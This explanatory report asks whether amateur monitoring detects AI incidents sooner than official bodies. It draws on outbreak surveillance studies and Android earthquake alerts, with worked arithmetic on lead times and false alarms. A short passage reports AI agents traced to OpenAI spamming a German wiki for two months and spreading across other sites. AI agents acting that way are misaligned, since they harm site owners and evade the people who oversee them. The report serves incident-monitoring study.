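# Can distributed amateur monitoring detect AI incidents and misuse earlier than official bodies?

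## What it means to detect an AI incident first

In distributed amateur monitoring, many people or devices outside government and the company responsible watch for incidents without central command. Versions of it exist in outbreak reporting, earthquake sensing and war crimes investigation. With artificial intelligence (AI), the watchers range from a user who posts a screenshot of a dangerous answer to a hobbyist who searches public websites for traces of a runaway program. Official bodies are the regulators, government agencies, public safety institutes and international organizations with a mandate to learn of such incidents. Whether amateurs learn of AI incidents sooner depends partly on the facts and partly on what "sooner" means.

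An outsider can learn of an incident before the public, the developer or an official body, and being ahead of one implies little about being ahead of the others. Being ahead of the public only means that the news had not yet appeared. The developer, the company that builds or runs the AI system, is much harder to beat because it holds the logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems, while public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. An official body often cannot observe the system directly and depends on the developer, the press or a complaint. A volunteer may therefore detect an incident a month before the regulator but two months after a developer that did not disclose it.

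A lead time is the interval between one party's detection of an event and another's, so reporting one requires naming both parties and giving the date each detected the event. How useful the lead is also depends on who the parties are. Detecting a fault before the developer does is most useful while the fault is still running, because the developer can switch the system off. A lead over the official body helps most when the developer already knows about the fault and keeps quiet.

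### Incidents, near misses and misuse

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. This definition comes from *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The harm can be injury or damage to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.

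A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda put near misses in a separate category, "AI hazard". They include misuse in their definition of an incident, whether or not the user intended it. For questions of detection, it is more useful to define misuse narrowly as the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Someone who does this has reason to hide it. A scam that uses a cloned voice is misuse, and it is also an AI incident once the victim has lost money.

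*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident, which differ in what they cover. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, includes alleged harms and near harms, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires reports only of serious harm that has already happened. A volunteer could therefore log an event that the official channel does not cover, and a simple count would treat it as an official failure.

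Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish flaws from near misses and harm events. A flaw is a condition of the system, such as a safeguard that a certain phrasing defeats. It becomes a near miss or a harm event only when something happens in the world. Much of what enthusiasts post about AI systems concerns flaws. Reporting them can be valuable, but it is not early detection of an incident. Near misses are probably the hardest for outsiders to detect, because nobody is hurt or complains, and the only evidence may be in the developer's logs.

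### Five moments that people run together

Occurrence is when the event happens. First notice is when somebody sees that something is wrong. Verification establishes that the event happened as described, and attribution establishes which system, company or person was responsible. Public disclosure is when everybody else can read about it. The order varies. For example, a user who posts a screenshot within a minute discloses the event before anyone has verified it.

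Public health has the most practice in keeping such dates apart. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 41 outbreaks and similar events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The target allows seven days to detect an event, one day to notify an authority and seven days to complete the first response. They defined the detection date as the date the event was "first recorded by any source or in any system". The median time to detection was 6 days (range 0 to 157), and the median time from detection to notifying a health authority was 0 days (maximum 24). The delay therefore typically came before anyone had recorded the event. But those countries have an established reporting chain from clinic to ministry. Someone who complains about a chatbot on a forum has no such chain, so for AI the delay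 between detection and notifying a regulator could easily be the longer one.

Even the date an incident began can depend on a convention. For a disease that is always present at some level, Bochner and colleagues dated emergence from the day cases rose a set amount above the baseline. Dating an incident in which a chatbot slowly worsens the condition of many vulnerable users would require a similar rule.

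First notice is even harder to define. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* dates an outbreak's discovery from the earliest of a dozen events, including a patient's first hospital or medical visit and reports from informal sources such as ProMED, an email service for outbreak news. By that rule, an outbreak can count as discovered before any doctor has recognized it. The same ambiguity has arisen with AI agents, systems that take actions such as using websites over many steps. In 2026, agents traced to OpenAI covered a German programming wiki with messages. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the activity as undetected until late August. According to tbreak, however, the wiki's moderator was already removing unwanted pages in June, though researchers later identified them as part of an AI incident.

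A report can fail verification because it proves unsubstantiated or because nobody reaches a conclusion. *Rumors of disease in the global village* covers the World Health Organization's results from checking rumours of outbreaks between July 1997 and July 1999. Staff settled most reports within a few days. Of 69 events that they followed up but left off their circulated list, most did not meet the criteria. Four proved unsubstantiated, including two reports of smallpox, and staff never reached a conclusion on seven. An amateur report that nobody can confirm or refute is like those seven, and it is a mistake to count it as a success or a false alarm.

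The first observer to notice an incident may not be the first to confirm it. Suppose a volunteer notices an odd pattern on day 3 and a regulator hears of it on day 10. The regulator obtains the developer's logs and confirms the event on day 12, while the volunteer can only compare public posts and confirms it on day 20. Inside access tends to be an even greater advantage for attribution. Volunteers who looked for further agent activity after the wiki story traced it to at least 14 websites but could not tie most of the new sites to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

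Existing reporting forms are not enough to establish who detected an incident first. The European Commission's template has separate fields for an incident's start, end and detection, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's form, which has 29 fields. Only one is for a date, the optional "date of first known occurrence". Anyone measuring lead time has to reconstruct it from posts, logs and press reports.

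### Who the amateurs are

The word "amateur" covers people with very different chances of seeing an incident. Unpaid volunteers choose where to search and can spend many hours on it, but they see only what is public.

Affected users encounter incidents directly, without searching for them, so they are closest to the moment an incident occurs. However, each user knows of only one case and may not realize that an AI system was involved. Reports from users and other people remain important even where much of the monitoring is automated. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those people may include the companies' own engineers, so outsiders reported at most that share.

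Independent researchers and small nonprofits are amateurs only in that they have no mandate or privileged access, and many of them are paid. There are few of them, but unlike most users, they can verify incidents. According to Wei and Heim, most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

Passive crowds consist of people whose devices collect observations without the owners having to notice anything. A phone with a motion sensor can detect shaking and send the reading to a company, which combines it with readings from other phones and decides whether to raise an earthquake alarm. AI has no close equivalent so far because automatic usage data from an AI product normally go to the developer, whose own product is at fault, whereas the company that collects the phone readings did not cause the earthquake.

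### Why many weak observers can beat one strong one

Suppose each observer has a probability *p* of noticing a given incident, and that they notice independently of one another. One observer misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001, a single observer is close to useless, but the chance that somebody notices rises to about 63% with 1,000 observers, 86% with 2,000, and 95% with 3,000. Each additional thousand adds less than the one before. An expert who catches nine incidents in ten is as likely to notice an incident as a group of roughly 2,300 such observers.

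Biologists use the same reasoning for animals that watch for predators in groups. In *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, each animal scans at some rate, and a predator succeeds only if it finds a window of length *τ* in which no animal looks up. If the scans are independent, the group detects the predator with probability 1 − e^(−*Sτ*), where *S* is the sum of the individual rates. At the same scanning rates, a crowd is therefore much more likely to detect an incident that unfolds over two months than one that is over in an hour. There is some evidence that the same mathematics describes people looking for faults. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) found across 11 studies that a Poisson process, the kind of random process behind the predator formula, fitted the discovery of problems as the number of testers or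 evaluators grew.

The animal model assumes that whoever spots the predator warns the rest, which human crowds often fail to do. In the example with 3,000 observers, an average of three people notice. The 95% is the chance that at least one person notices, and it doesn't account for whether anybody listens to them.

The other weak point is independence among watchers, which field studies of animals often fail to find. According to *Multiple Sentinels in a Cooperative Breeder Synchronize Rather Than Coordinate Gazing*, individuals in many species are more likely to start watching when others are already watching, which lengthens the periods when no animal is on guard. People who follow the same feeds and chase the same story plausibly behave the same way.

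A blind spot that every observer shares is worse than bunching. If 40% of incidents leave no public trace, *p* is zero for those incidents and no number of outsiders will find them. The 3,000 observers would catch 95% of the remainder, or 57% of the total, and 3 million observers would still catch no more than 60%. The 40% is only an illustration, but the problem is real. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report that incident databases built from news stories over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harms. They also warn that raw incident counts mix how readily people report, how widely they use AI and how often that use does harm. A rising count is therefore poor evidence that a crowd has become better at noticing incidents.

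A different kind of observer helps when the others share a blind spot. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where US authorities collect reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife through at least 11 systems. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports in the main database, but they also added information to another 7% that came from elsewhere.

### False alarms and the cost of checking

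Few posts describe real incidents, so even a good screen produces mostly false alarms. If 200 of a million posts describe real incidents, a screen that catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 160 real incidents and about 10,000 other posts. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 1.6%.

The flagged posts then go through a second screen of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first one's. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a person needs half an hour to check each alarm.

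| | Real incidents flagged | False alarms | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 160 | about 10,000 | 1.6% | about 5,100 |
| Two independent screens | 128 | about 100 | 56% | about 114 |

The second screen also misses 32 more incidents, which lowers sensitivity to 64%. The gain in precision depends almost entirely on the two screens raising false alarms independently. If the second screen repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain and precision would be 2.5%.

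Searching where real incidents are more common helps as much as using a better screen. If 1 post in 100 described a real incident instead of 1 in 5,000, the first screen alone would reach a precision of about 45%. The OECD's monitor narrows the pool this way before it classifies anything. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports that a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies about 1,000 AI-related events, which language models reduce to around 10 incidents or hazards (elsewhere the page gives an average of 30). A smaller OpenAI model makes the first cut and a larger one rechecks what is left. Two models from one company probably share some of their mistakes, so the second pass is unlikely to help as much as the independent screen in the table. The OECD also states that it does not independently verify the news reports,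 so the checking is left to whoever uses the list.

Adding observers makes a crowd more likely to catch a real incident, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. If each of the 3,000 observers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking a given harmless event for an incident, the chance that at least one of them does so is 26%. Requiring two independent reports before raising an alarm cuts this to about 4%, but also lowers the chance of catching a real incident from 95% to 80%. It also delays the alarm until the second report arrives, which undermines the purpose of using a crowd to detect incidents sooner.

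The number of incidents a crowd can confirm is therefore limited by how many alarms it can check. A volunteer group with 100 hours can check 200 alarms. About three of those would be real incidents if they were drawn at random from the output of the single screen, compared with about 112 if they were drawn from the output of the two screens. In both cases, recruiting more people to send in posts would lengthen the queue without adding confirmed incidents, unless some of the recruits checked alarms.

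## Comparative studies of informal and official outbreak reports

Disease outbreaks are the best-measured case of informal monitoring alongside official reporting. Unofficial services have circulated outbreak rumours since the 1990s, and several teams have compared the dates of these services' reports with those of governments and the World Health Organization (WHO). The results range from unofficial reports leading by about two weeks to no reliable lead, largely because the studies chose different official dates for comparison.

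### How three services turn rumours into alerts

ProMED began in 1994 as an email list for 40 people who had attended a meeting on biological weapons. Anyone can send it a report, confidentially if they wish. *Unfettered flow* (Burki, 2023) describes ProMED's moderators as specialists in fields such as virology and veterinary disease who receive a stipend. They screen and comment on the reports, and also search news and social media themselves. When they cannot verify a worrying report, they usually post it as a request for information to thousands of researchers, health workers, officials and journalists, who help verify it.

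The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) belongs to the Public Health Agency of Canada and has run since 1997. Its software collects news articles about health hazards in nine languages, and human analysts sort them. Health agencies paid a subscription for the results, according to Madoff and Brownstein's *Rumors of Pandemic*.

HealthMap, which a team at Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2006, relied more on automation. Its software searched the web every hour in 15 languages, filtered the results by disease and place, and put them on a public map. Madoff and Brownstein, who ran ProMED and HealthMap respectively, mention that the software could mistake a "plague of cheating" in football for the disease, or place sick guinea pigs in Guinea. ProMED's staff corrected such entries by hand. All three services looked for reports of particular events, unlike Google Flu Trends,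 which estimated flu levels from search terms.

Only part of this monitoring is amateur. GPHIN is a government service, and experts filter the reports at ProMED. Amateurs mostly contribute at the start, by passing on a rumour or sending HealthMap an eyewitness report from a phone app. Even there they are probably a minority. *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014) traced 472 early reports from six services, including these three. News media and blogs supplied 62% of them, official sources and expert contributors 15%, and another of the six services 23%. The studies below therefore measure the speed of unofficial channels, most of which carry the work of journalists.

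### Which official date the studies used

A 2010 analysis by Chan and colleagues covered 281 outbreaks that WHO had confirmed between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public communication, according to *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, which later extended the data to 347 outbreaks. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) says that in the 2010 analysis, the first informal communication came 16 days before WHO's public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News. The gap is similar in the extended data, where the median was 32 days to public communication and 49 days to WHO's bulletin.

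The extended study kept Chan's definitions, which count a local authority's announcement as public communication. Those 16 days therefore don't measure a lead over officials in general, and part of the gap is probably one official body announcing before another. The bulletin's date is also weak evidence of when WHO found out, because WHO may already be working on an outbreak before it publishes anything, as Madoff and Brownstein acknowledge. Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023), in *Global public health intelligence*, describe a closed website where WHO informs governments in confidence, and some events never reach the public bulletin.

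Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, examined whether governmental or nongovernmental sources first told the public about outbreaks. They took 398 outbreaks from WHO's bulletin, searched ProMED's archive for the earliest communication about each, and had usable dates for 266. Governmental sources were first in 163 (61%) and nongovernmental sources in 103 (39%). When nongovernmental sources were first, they reported a median of 23 days after the outbreak began, compared with 33 days when governmental sources were first.

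This ten-day difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). After adjustment for region and period, nongovernmental reports came about 5% sooner, with a confidence interval from 23% sooner to 18% later. Mondor and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small sample. Even a significant difference would not have measured lead time, because the two medians describe different outbreaks. Journalists and doctors may be more likely to report first when an outbreak is conspicuous from the beginning. Bahk and colleagues nevertheless cite the figure as a ten-day lag by governments.

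Bahk and colleagues compared informal and official reports of the same outbreaks. HealthMap had built a feed from more than 700 official channels, including ministries' websites, Facebook pages and Twitter accounts. Between June and December 2012 the feed picked up 170 first reports of outbreaks, and the study found a matching informal report for 111. The official report came a median of 1.26 days later. Informal sources were first in 70% of the pairs, while officials were ahead by a day or more in 18%. Some leads were very short. On 24 July, the BBC reported seven cases of Legionnaires' disease in Stoke-on-Trent 31 minutes before the UK's Health Protection Agency reported the same cases.

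The informal and official reports had the same information in 61% of the pairs, and the official report had more in 22%, so the informal reports were not obviously worse. The extra information was usually a higher case count or laboratory confirmation. In those pairs, the official report came a median of 6.78 days after the informal one, presumably partly because it took time to confirm the cases.

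How the sample was selected matters more than the 1.26-day figure. The analysis excludes the 59 official reports that had no informal match. If officials were first in all of those, informal sources led in about 78 of 170 outbreaks, or 46%. The sample is also biased against informal sources, because the search began with official reports and so missed any outbreak that officials never reported, however early someone else did. Outsiders are most useful in those outbreaks.

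### A weekly bulletin as the benchmark

Barboza and colleagues tested six services against the French public health institute's weekly bulletin on outbreaks abroad. The bulletin contained 86 suitable events in 2010. Two of the institute's epidemiologists searched each service's records for the earliest report of each event. Individual services reported between 71% and 85% of the events before the bulletin did, and for 84 of the 86, at least one service was earlier.

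It was easy for the services to report an event before this bulletin did, because the bulletin came out on Wednesdays and included only events that staff had already verified. An event verified on a Thursday had to wait six days. The institute also used services like these to find events, so an event that all of them missed was much less likely to appear in the bulletin. The 98% is therefore not an estimate of how many of the world's outbreaks the services catch. It does not measure their false alarms either, because the epidemiologists searched only for events they knew to be real. Searching for a known disease in a known province is also easier than noticing the same report among thousands of others on the day it appears.

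The benchmark is better suited to comparing the services with each other, which helps show whether many observers are better than one. If the six had caught events independently at their measured rates, all six would have been in time for about 15 of the 86 events, and the chance of all six being late for a given event would have been about 1 in 5,000. All six were actually in time for 30 events and late for 2, so they tended to succeed and fail together. Some events are easier to find than others, but the services also copied from each other. BioCaster, a Japanese system, took 49% of its reports from others of the six, and HealthMap took 39%.

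When Barboza and colleagues excluded copied reports, the range across services widened to 43–71%. Services with human moderators, including ProMED and GPHIN, were 53% more likely than automated ones to detect an event themselves in time, after adjustment for language, region and disease.

Monitors do not always copy each other. *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* (Valentin, Boudoua and colleagues, 2023) compared HealthMap with PADI-web, a French animal health scanner, on 351 bird flu outbreaks that governments reported to the World Organisation for Animal Health between July 2018 and June 2019. From English-language news, PADI-web found 57% of the outbreaks and HealthMap found 17%. Both scanners found 33 of the same outbreaks, close to the 34 expected if they were independent. Together they found 64%.

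### Whether the informal lead shrank

Bahk and colleagues compared their 1.26-day informal lead with three earlier results and concluded that the lead was steadily shrinking. One of the three came from Tsai and colleagues' 2013 comparison of ProMED's and WHO's reports of bird flu and H1N1 flu. The four results differ in what they count as the official date, so the decline from 16 to 10, 4 and 1.26 days does not necessarily show that official reporting improved rapidly.

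| Study | Outbreaks | Difference | Official date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | WHO-confirmed, 1996–2009 | 16 days | WHO's public bulletin |
| Mondor and colleagues | WHO-confirmed, 1996–2009 | 10 days, between different outbreaks | First public report by any governmental source |
| Tsai and colleagues | Bird flu and H1N1, 2003–2009 | 4.09 days | WHO reports |
| Bahk and colleagues | All infectious diseases, June–December 2012 | 1.26 days | First report on any of 700 official online feeds |

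The first three periods overlap almost completely, so the fall from 16 days to 4 cannot be a change over time. The last study counts a ministry's tweet as an official report, which would have shortened the lag even if no government had become faster at reporting. Bahk and colleagues note that their feed may have captured unusually prompt official sources.

Trends within a single study are better evidence. Mondor and colleagues found that the time governments took to make a first public report fell by about 6% a year. The time for nongovernmental sources fell by about 4% a year, but this trend was not statistically significant. The gap between the two median times was 10.5 days before the 2003 SARS epidemic and 7.5 days after it, so governments may have caught up a little.

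WHO's bulletin apparently did not catch up with the first public reports. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, the time to first public communication fell by 2.5% a year and the time to WHO's bulletin by 2.1%. More recent data suggest that long leads over international notices still occur. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* that, between June and October 2023, the Korean disease control agency found eight events in open sources an average of 20 days before WHO listed them (range 5 to 41). These were only eight of the 425 events the agency detected, and the agency is itself an official body.

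In the bird flu study, PADI-web found 47 outbreaks before their official notification to the World Organisation for Animal Health, one of them by 112 days, and HealthMap found 26. Valentin and colleagues traced each early report back through the sources it cited and found that most began with a national or local veterinary authority. The news reached the press and then the scanner before the formal notification arrived. The scanners were therefore ahead of the international body, but an official had usually known about the outbreak before they did.

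Together, the studies suggest that informal reports now appear about a day before those of national authorities where ministries publish online, and can still appear weeks before international notices. The one-day estimate is based on seven months of data from 2012 and could easily be out of date.

### False alarms and the amount of reading

Researchers have measured precision much less often than speed, and they differ in what they count as a correct alarm. In the bird flu study, two epidemiologists judged 83% of PADI-web's 408 news reports and 71% of HealthMap's 163 to be relevant, meaning that they described at least one outbreak, real or not. About 13% of the events in PADI-web's relevant reports and 12% of those in HealthMap's matched no official record. Valentin and colleagues could not tell whether these were false alarms or outbreaks that governments had failed to report, so they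 did not calculate a false alarm rate.

In October 2026, ProMED's front page, *Protecting Global Health, One Alert at a Time*, listed a post of 4 October about a laboratory worker in Irkutsk, Russia, who had died of pneumonic plague. According to its heading, a Russian-language post from the next day covered a fatal pneumonia in the Irkutsk region and a refutation of the suspected plague. If the refutation is right, ProMED corrected a false alarm within a day. But governments have an interest in denying plague, so a denial is less conclusive than a laboratory result.

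Few of the rumours that WHO checked but left off its list in the late 1990s proved unsubstantiated, so fabrication seems to be a smaller problem than irrelevance. The main burden is the time spent reading irrelevant reports. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, measured this at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. For two weeks in July 2023, an officer screened articles from 56 selected sources while an evaluator screened a broader set of more than 1,000 sources. The team reported 20 signals, its term for possible threats worth passing on.

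| | 56 sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals caught, of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The broader set caught one more signal and was a median of half a day faster. At 20 seconds an article, the extra reading would take about 190 hours. The four signals that neither set contained came from restricted official channels and the team's own mailbox, so reading more public news would not have revealed them. The test lasted only two weeks and counted only the 20 signals the team knew about, so both sets may have missed others. Similarly, Korea's agency got 425 events from 99,945 articles, or 0.4%.

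### What the early warnings of SARS and COVID-19 changed

On 10 February 2003, ProMED posted an email from Stephen Cunnion, a doctor and health consultant, asking whether anybody knew about a rumour from Guangzhou, in the Chinese province of Guangdong. He had heard it from someone whose acquaintance in a teachers' chat room lived in the city and had written that hospitals there "have been closed and people are dying". Within 24 hours, according to Burki, officials in Guangdong publicly acknowledged 305 cases of what became known as SARS. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* recounts that China's health ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths to WHO on 11 February, and later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November 2002.

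ProMED's post therefore preceded the ministry's report to WHO by one day, 86 days into the outbreak. Officials had a count of 305 cases ready overnight, so they must have been tracking the outbreak for some time before the rumour was posted. The post may have forced the ministry's disclosure, though the timing alone does not prove it. Neither the post nor the disclosure stopped the virus from leaving China. In late February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infected other travellers there, and SARS eventually spread to 29 countries and killed 774 people.

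With COVID-19, ProMED was again one day ahead of the official announcement, this time about a month after the earliest known patient fell ill. On the evening of 30 December 2019, a colleague in Taiwan sent a Chinese social media report to Marjorie Pollack, a ProMED moderator. She and others spent an hour and a half looking for a second, independent source, and ProMED posted the same day. The Wuhan health authority announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia the next day, so the authority must already have been collecting cases here, too. HealthMap and PADI-web did not find their first reports until 31 December (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020, *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*).

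That day probably could not have changed much, given how long the next steps took. Officials did not identify the virus until about 9 January 2020, and confirmation that it spread between people came around 20 January. ProMED's moderators recognized a resemblance to SARS and asked for test results, but could not produce any themselves. Pollack's judgement may have mattered more than the extra day. She treated the outbreak as similar to SARS from the first evening, whereas an automated system in the US that flagged it at about the same time rated its seriousness at 3 out of 5.

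Informal sources had a longer lead in the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, but it made even less difference. HealthMap flagged a news story about a respiratory outbreak in the Mexican state of Veracruz on 1 April 2009. On 11 April, WHO's regional office asked Mexico to verify the reports, and Mexico confirmed a respiratory outbreak the next day. But identifying the virus as new required laboratory tests on samples, the first from a boy in San Diego. ProMED's first post on human cases, on 22 April, cited the US government's publication. Madoff and Brownstein concede that informal systems played "a relatively minor role". According to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference in the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic?*, faster testing might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April, but the virus had already spread too widely to contain by then.

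The median time to discovery of outbreaks fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 days in 2008, but it is unclear whether faster detection generally improves their outcome. One of the researchers behind the 2010 analysis wrote in a comment for MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* that the idea makes intuitive sense but that "right now we lack evidence to prove that".

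### How WHO took up unofficial reports

WHO was relying on informal sources before any treaty mentioned them. Heymann and Rodier, who worked on outbreak alerts at WHO, wrote in 2001 that informal sources were the first to identify 65% of the outbreaks WHO learned of. Mondor and colleagues could not reproduce this figure and found 39%. The figures may be compatible, because Mondor's team counted who first told the public anywhere, while Heymann and Rodier were describing how news reached WHO. If a provincial health department announces an outbreak and WHO reads about it in a newspaper, Mondor's team would count the government as first, while Heymann and Rodier would count the newspaper.

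After SARS, this practice became a formal procedure. WHO's office for the Western Pacific set up "rumour surveillance" in 2004, with one trainee epidemiologist scanning the media every day, according to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region*. The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement between countries, took effect in June 2007. It authorizes WHO to ask governments to verify unofficial reports, even when those governments have not come forward themselves. It also requires governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of events that may be of international concern.

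Hamblion and colleagues describe how this works in practice. The public can supply the first hint, but staff with an official mandate do all of the filtering. For example, an analyst who finds a media article about unexpected deaths compares it with other reports and past trends and consults disease specialists. If the report meets preset criteria, WHO asks the country's designated contact office to confirm it, often with help from WHO's own staff, who are present in 147 countries and territories. Only a verified report becomes an "event" and receives a risk assessment.

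The main tool for that first step is now Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which WHO developed with the European Commission. *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic response* reports that EIOS gathered material from more than 13,000 sources during the pandemic. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organizations and networks were using it, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* page. On the same page, a staff member of the World Organisation for Animal Health estimates that information from the system leads to 10 to 15% of all official reports of exceptional animal health events. *Public health round-up* reports that an upgrade in late 2025 added new data sources and more AI.

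This makes it increasingly difficult to say whether amateurs or officials detected an outbreak first. An official who reads ProMED every morning learns of an outbreak within hours of the post, even if WHO's public notice takes another three weeks. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty group, cites a 2023 evaluation covering 22 countries in which EIOS detected half of health events before national announcements or official WHO communications. Because EIOS is a WHO-led system that draws on informal sources, this result is a success for both WHO and those sources.

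### How secure the services are

WHO increasingly uses open sources, but the services that monitor them can be interrupted, even when they have government funding, as GPHIN did. The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, reported in July 2020 that GPHIN had stopped issuing international alerts in May 2019, after managers began to require senior approval for them. GPHIN was therefore issuing no international alerts when COVID-19 appeared, although its analysts continued to scan the news. The alerts resumed in August 2020.

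ProMED struggled for money, although it cost only about US$1 million a year to run. Most of that went on stipends and computing, which donors are reluctant to fund. In January 2023, its former editor Lawrence Madoff told Burki that philanthropists wanted "the next big thing" and tended to overlook a service that had worked in much the same way for decades. That August, a group of moderators, who did skilled checking every day, suspended work over unpaid stipends and a plan to charge subscribers.

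ProMED survived, and its front page listed 21 posts for 5 October 2026, in English, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, along with a request for donations. About eight covered research, mostly on antibiotic resistance, and most of the rest covered outbreaks or individual cases. *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks That Included Ebola, Avian Influenza, Measles* (Davis, 2026) describes BEACON, a newer service at Boston University in which human monitors work with AI tools. In November 2026 BEACON's director presented preliminary evidence of the first known case of a cat infecting a person with bird flu.

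## Measurements from phones and eyewitnesses in earthquakes

Phones can detect an earthquake even if their owners don't notice it, whereas outbreak services depend on somebody recognizing an illness and writing about it. The largest phone-based system is Android Earthquake Alerts, which Google runs by default on most Android phones. It warns people only seconds ahead of the shaking. Its record is much clearer than that of the outbreak services, though, because instruments usually show within minutes whether an alert was right.

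### From a still phone to an alert

Phones contain an accelerometer, a motion sensor that manufacturers added so the display would rotate with the phone. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses it to detect earthquakes. While a phone is plugged in and lying still, its software checks for the sudden jump in acceleration that an earthquake's waves cause. When it detects one, the phone sends the readings and an approximate location to Google's servers. A knock on the table can cause the same jump, so the servers search for a single place and time of origin that would explain the detections from many phones. Once the fit is good enough, the servers classify the event as an earthquake, estimate its magnitude and calculate where and how strongly the ground will shake.

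If the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5, the servers alert phones in the affected area. A "Be Aware" alert, for weak shaking, is an ordinary notification that stays silent on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. A "Take Action" alert, for moderate or stronger shaking, overrides that setting, fills the screen and sounds an alarm.

Requiring many phones to trigger together filters out false alarms very effectively, as long as the phones' false triggers are independent. In the Earthquake Network, a similar but much smaller app, each phone sends about 30 false triggers a day, according to Steed (2021). Even if all 30 came during eight hours of charging, a phone would have only about a 1% chance of a false trigger in any given ten seconds. The chance that 20 phones out of 50 would trigger falsely in the same ten seconds by coincidence is practically zero.

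The alert can arrive before the shaking because an earthquake's first waves are fast but do little damage, and the destructive waves follow at about 3 to 3.5 km per second, as Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, explains. If the alert goes out *t* seconds after the earthquake starts, somebody *d* kilometres away gets a warning of roughly

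*d*/3.5 − *t* seconds.

With *t* = 6, that is about 51 seconds at 200 km, 23 seconds at 100 km and nothing at 20 km. People closest to the epicentre, who often face the worst shaking, therefore gain the least.

### Three false alerts in 1,279

*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three years of Android's earthquake warning system. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them, totalling 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) reports that the system had sent alerts for 1,279 events by the end of March 2024 and that only three were false, a precision of 99.8%.

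Thunderstorms caused two of the three false alerts by shaking phones over a wide area. The third happened when another system's alert made many phones vibrate. In each case a single cause set off many phones, so their triggers were not independent. To prevent more false alerts from thunderstorms, Google's engineers improved how the software models sound waves.

The warnings were less reliable than the detections. According to *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025), Google received 1,555,006 survey responses between February 2023 and April 2024 from people who had received an alert. Of these people, 85% had felt shaking. The alert reached 36% before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it. People chose whether to respond, and the survey excluded anybody who should have received an alert but did not.

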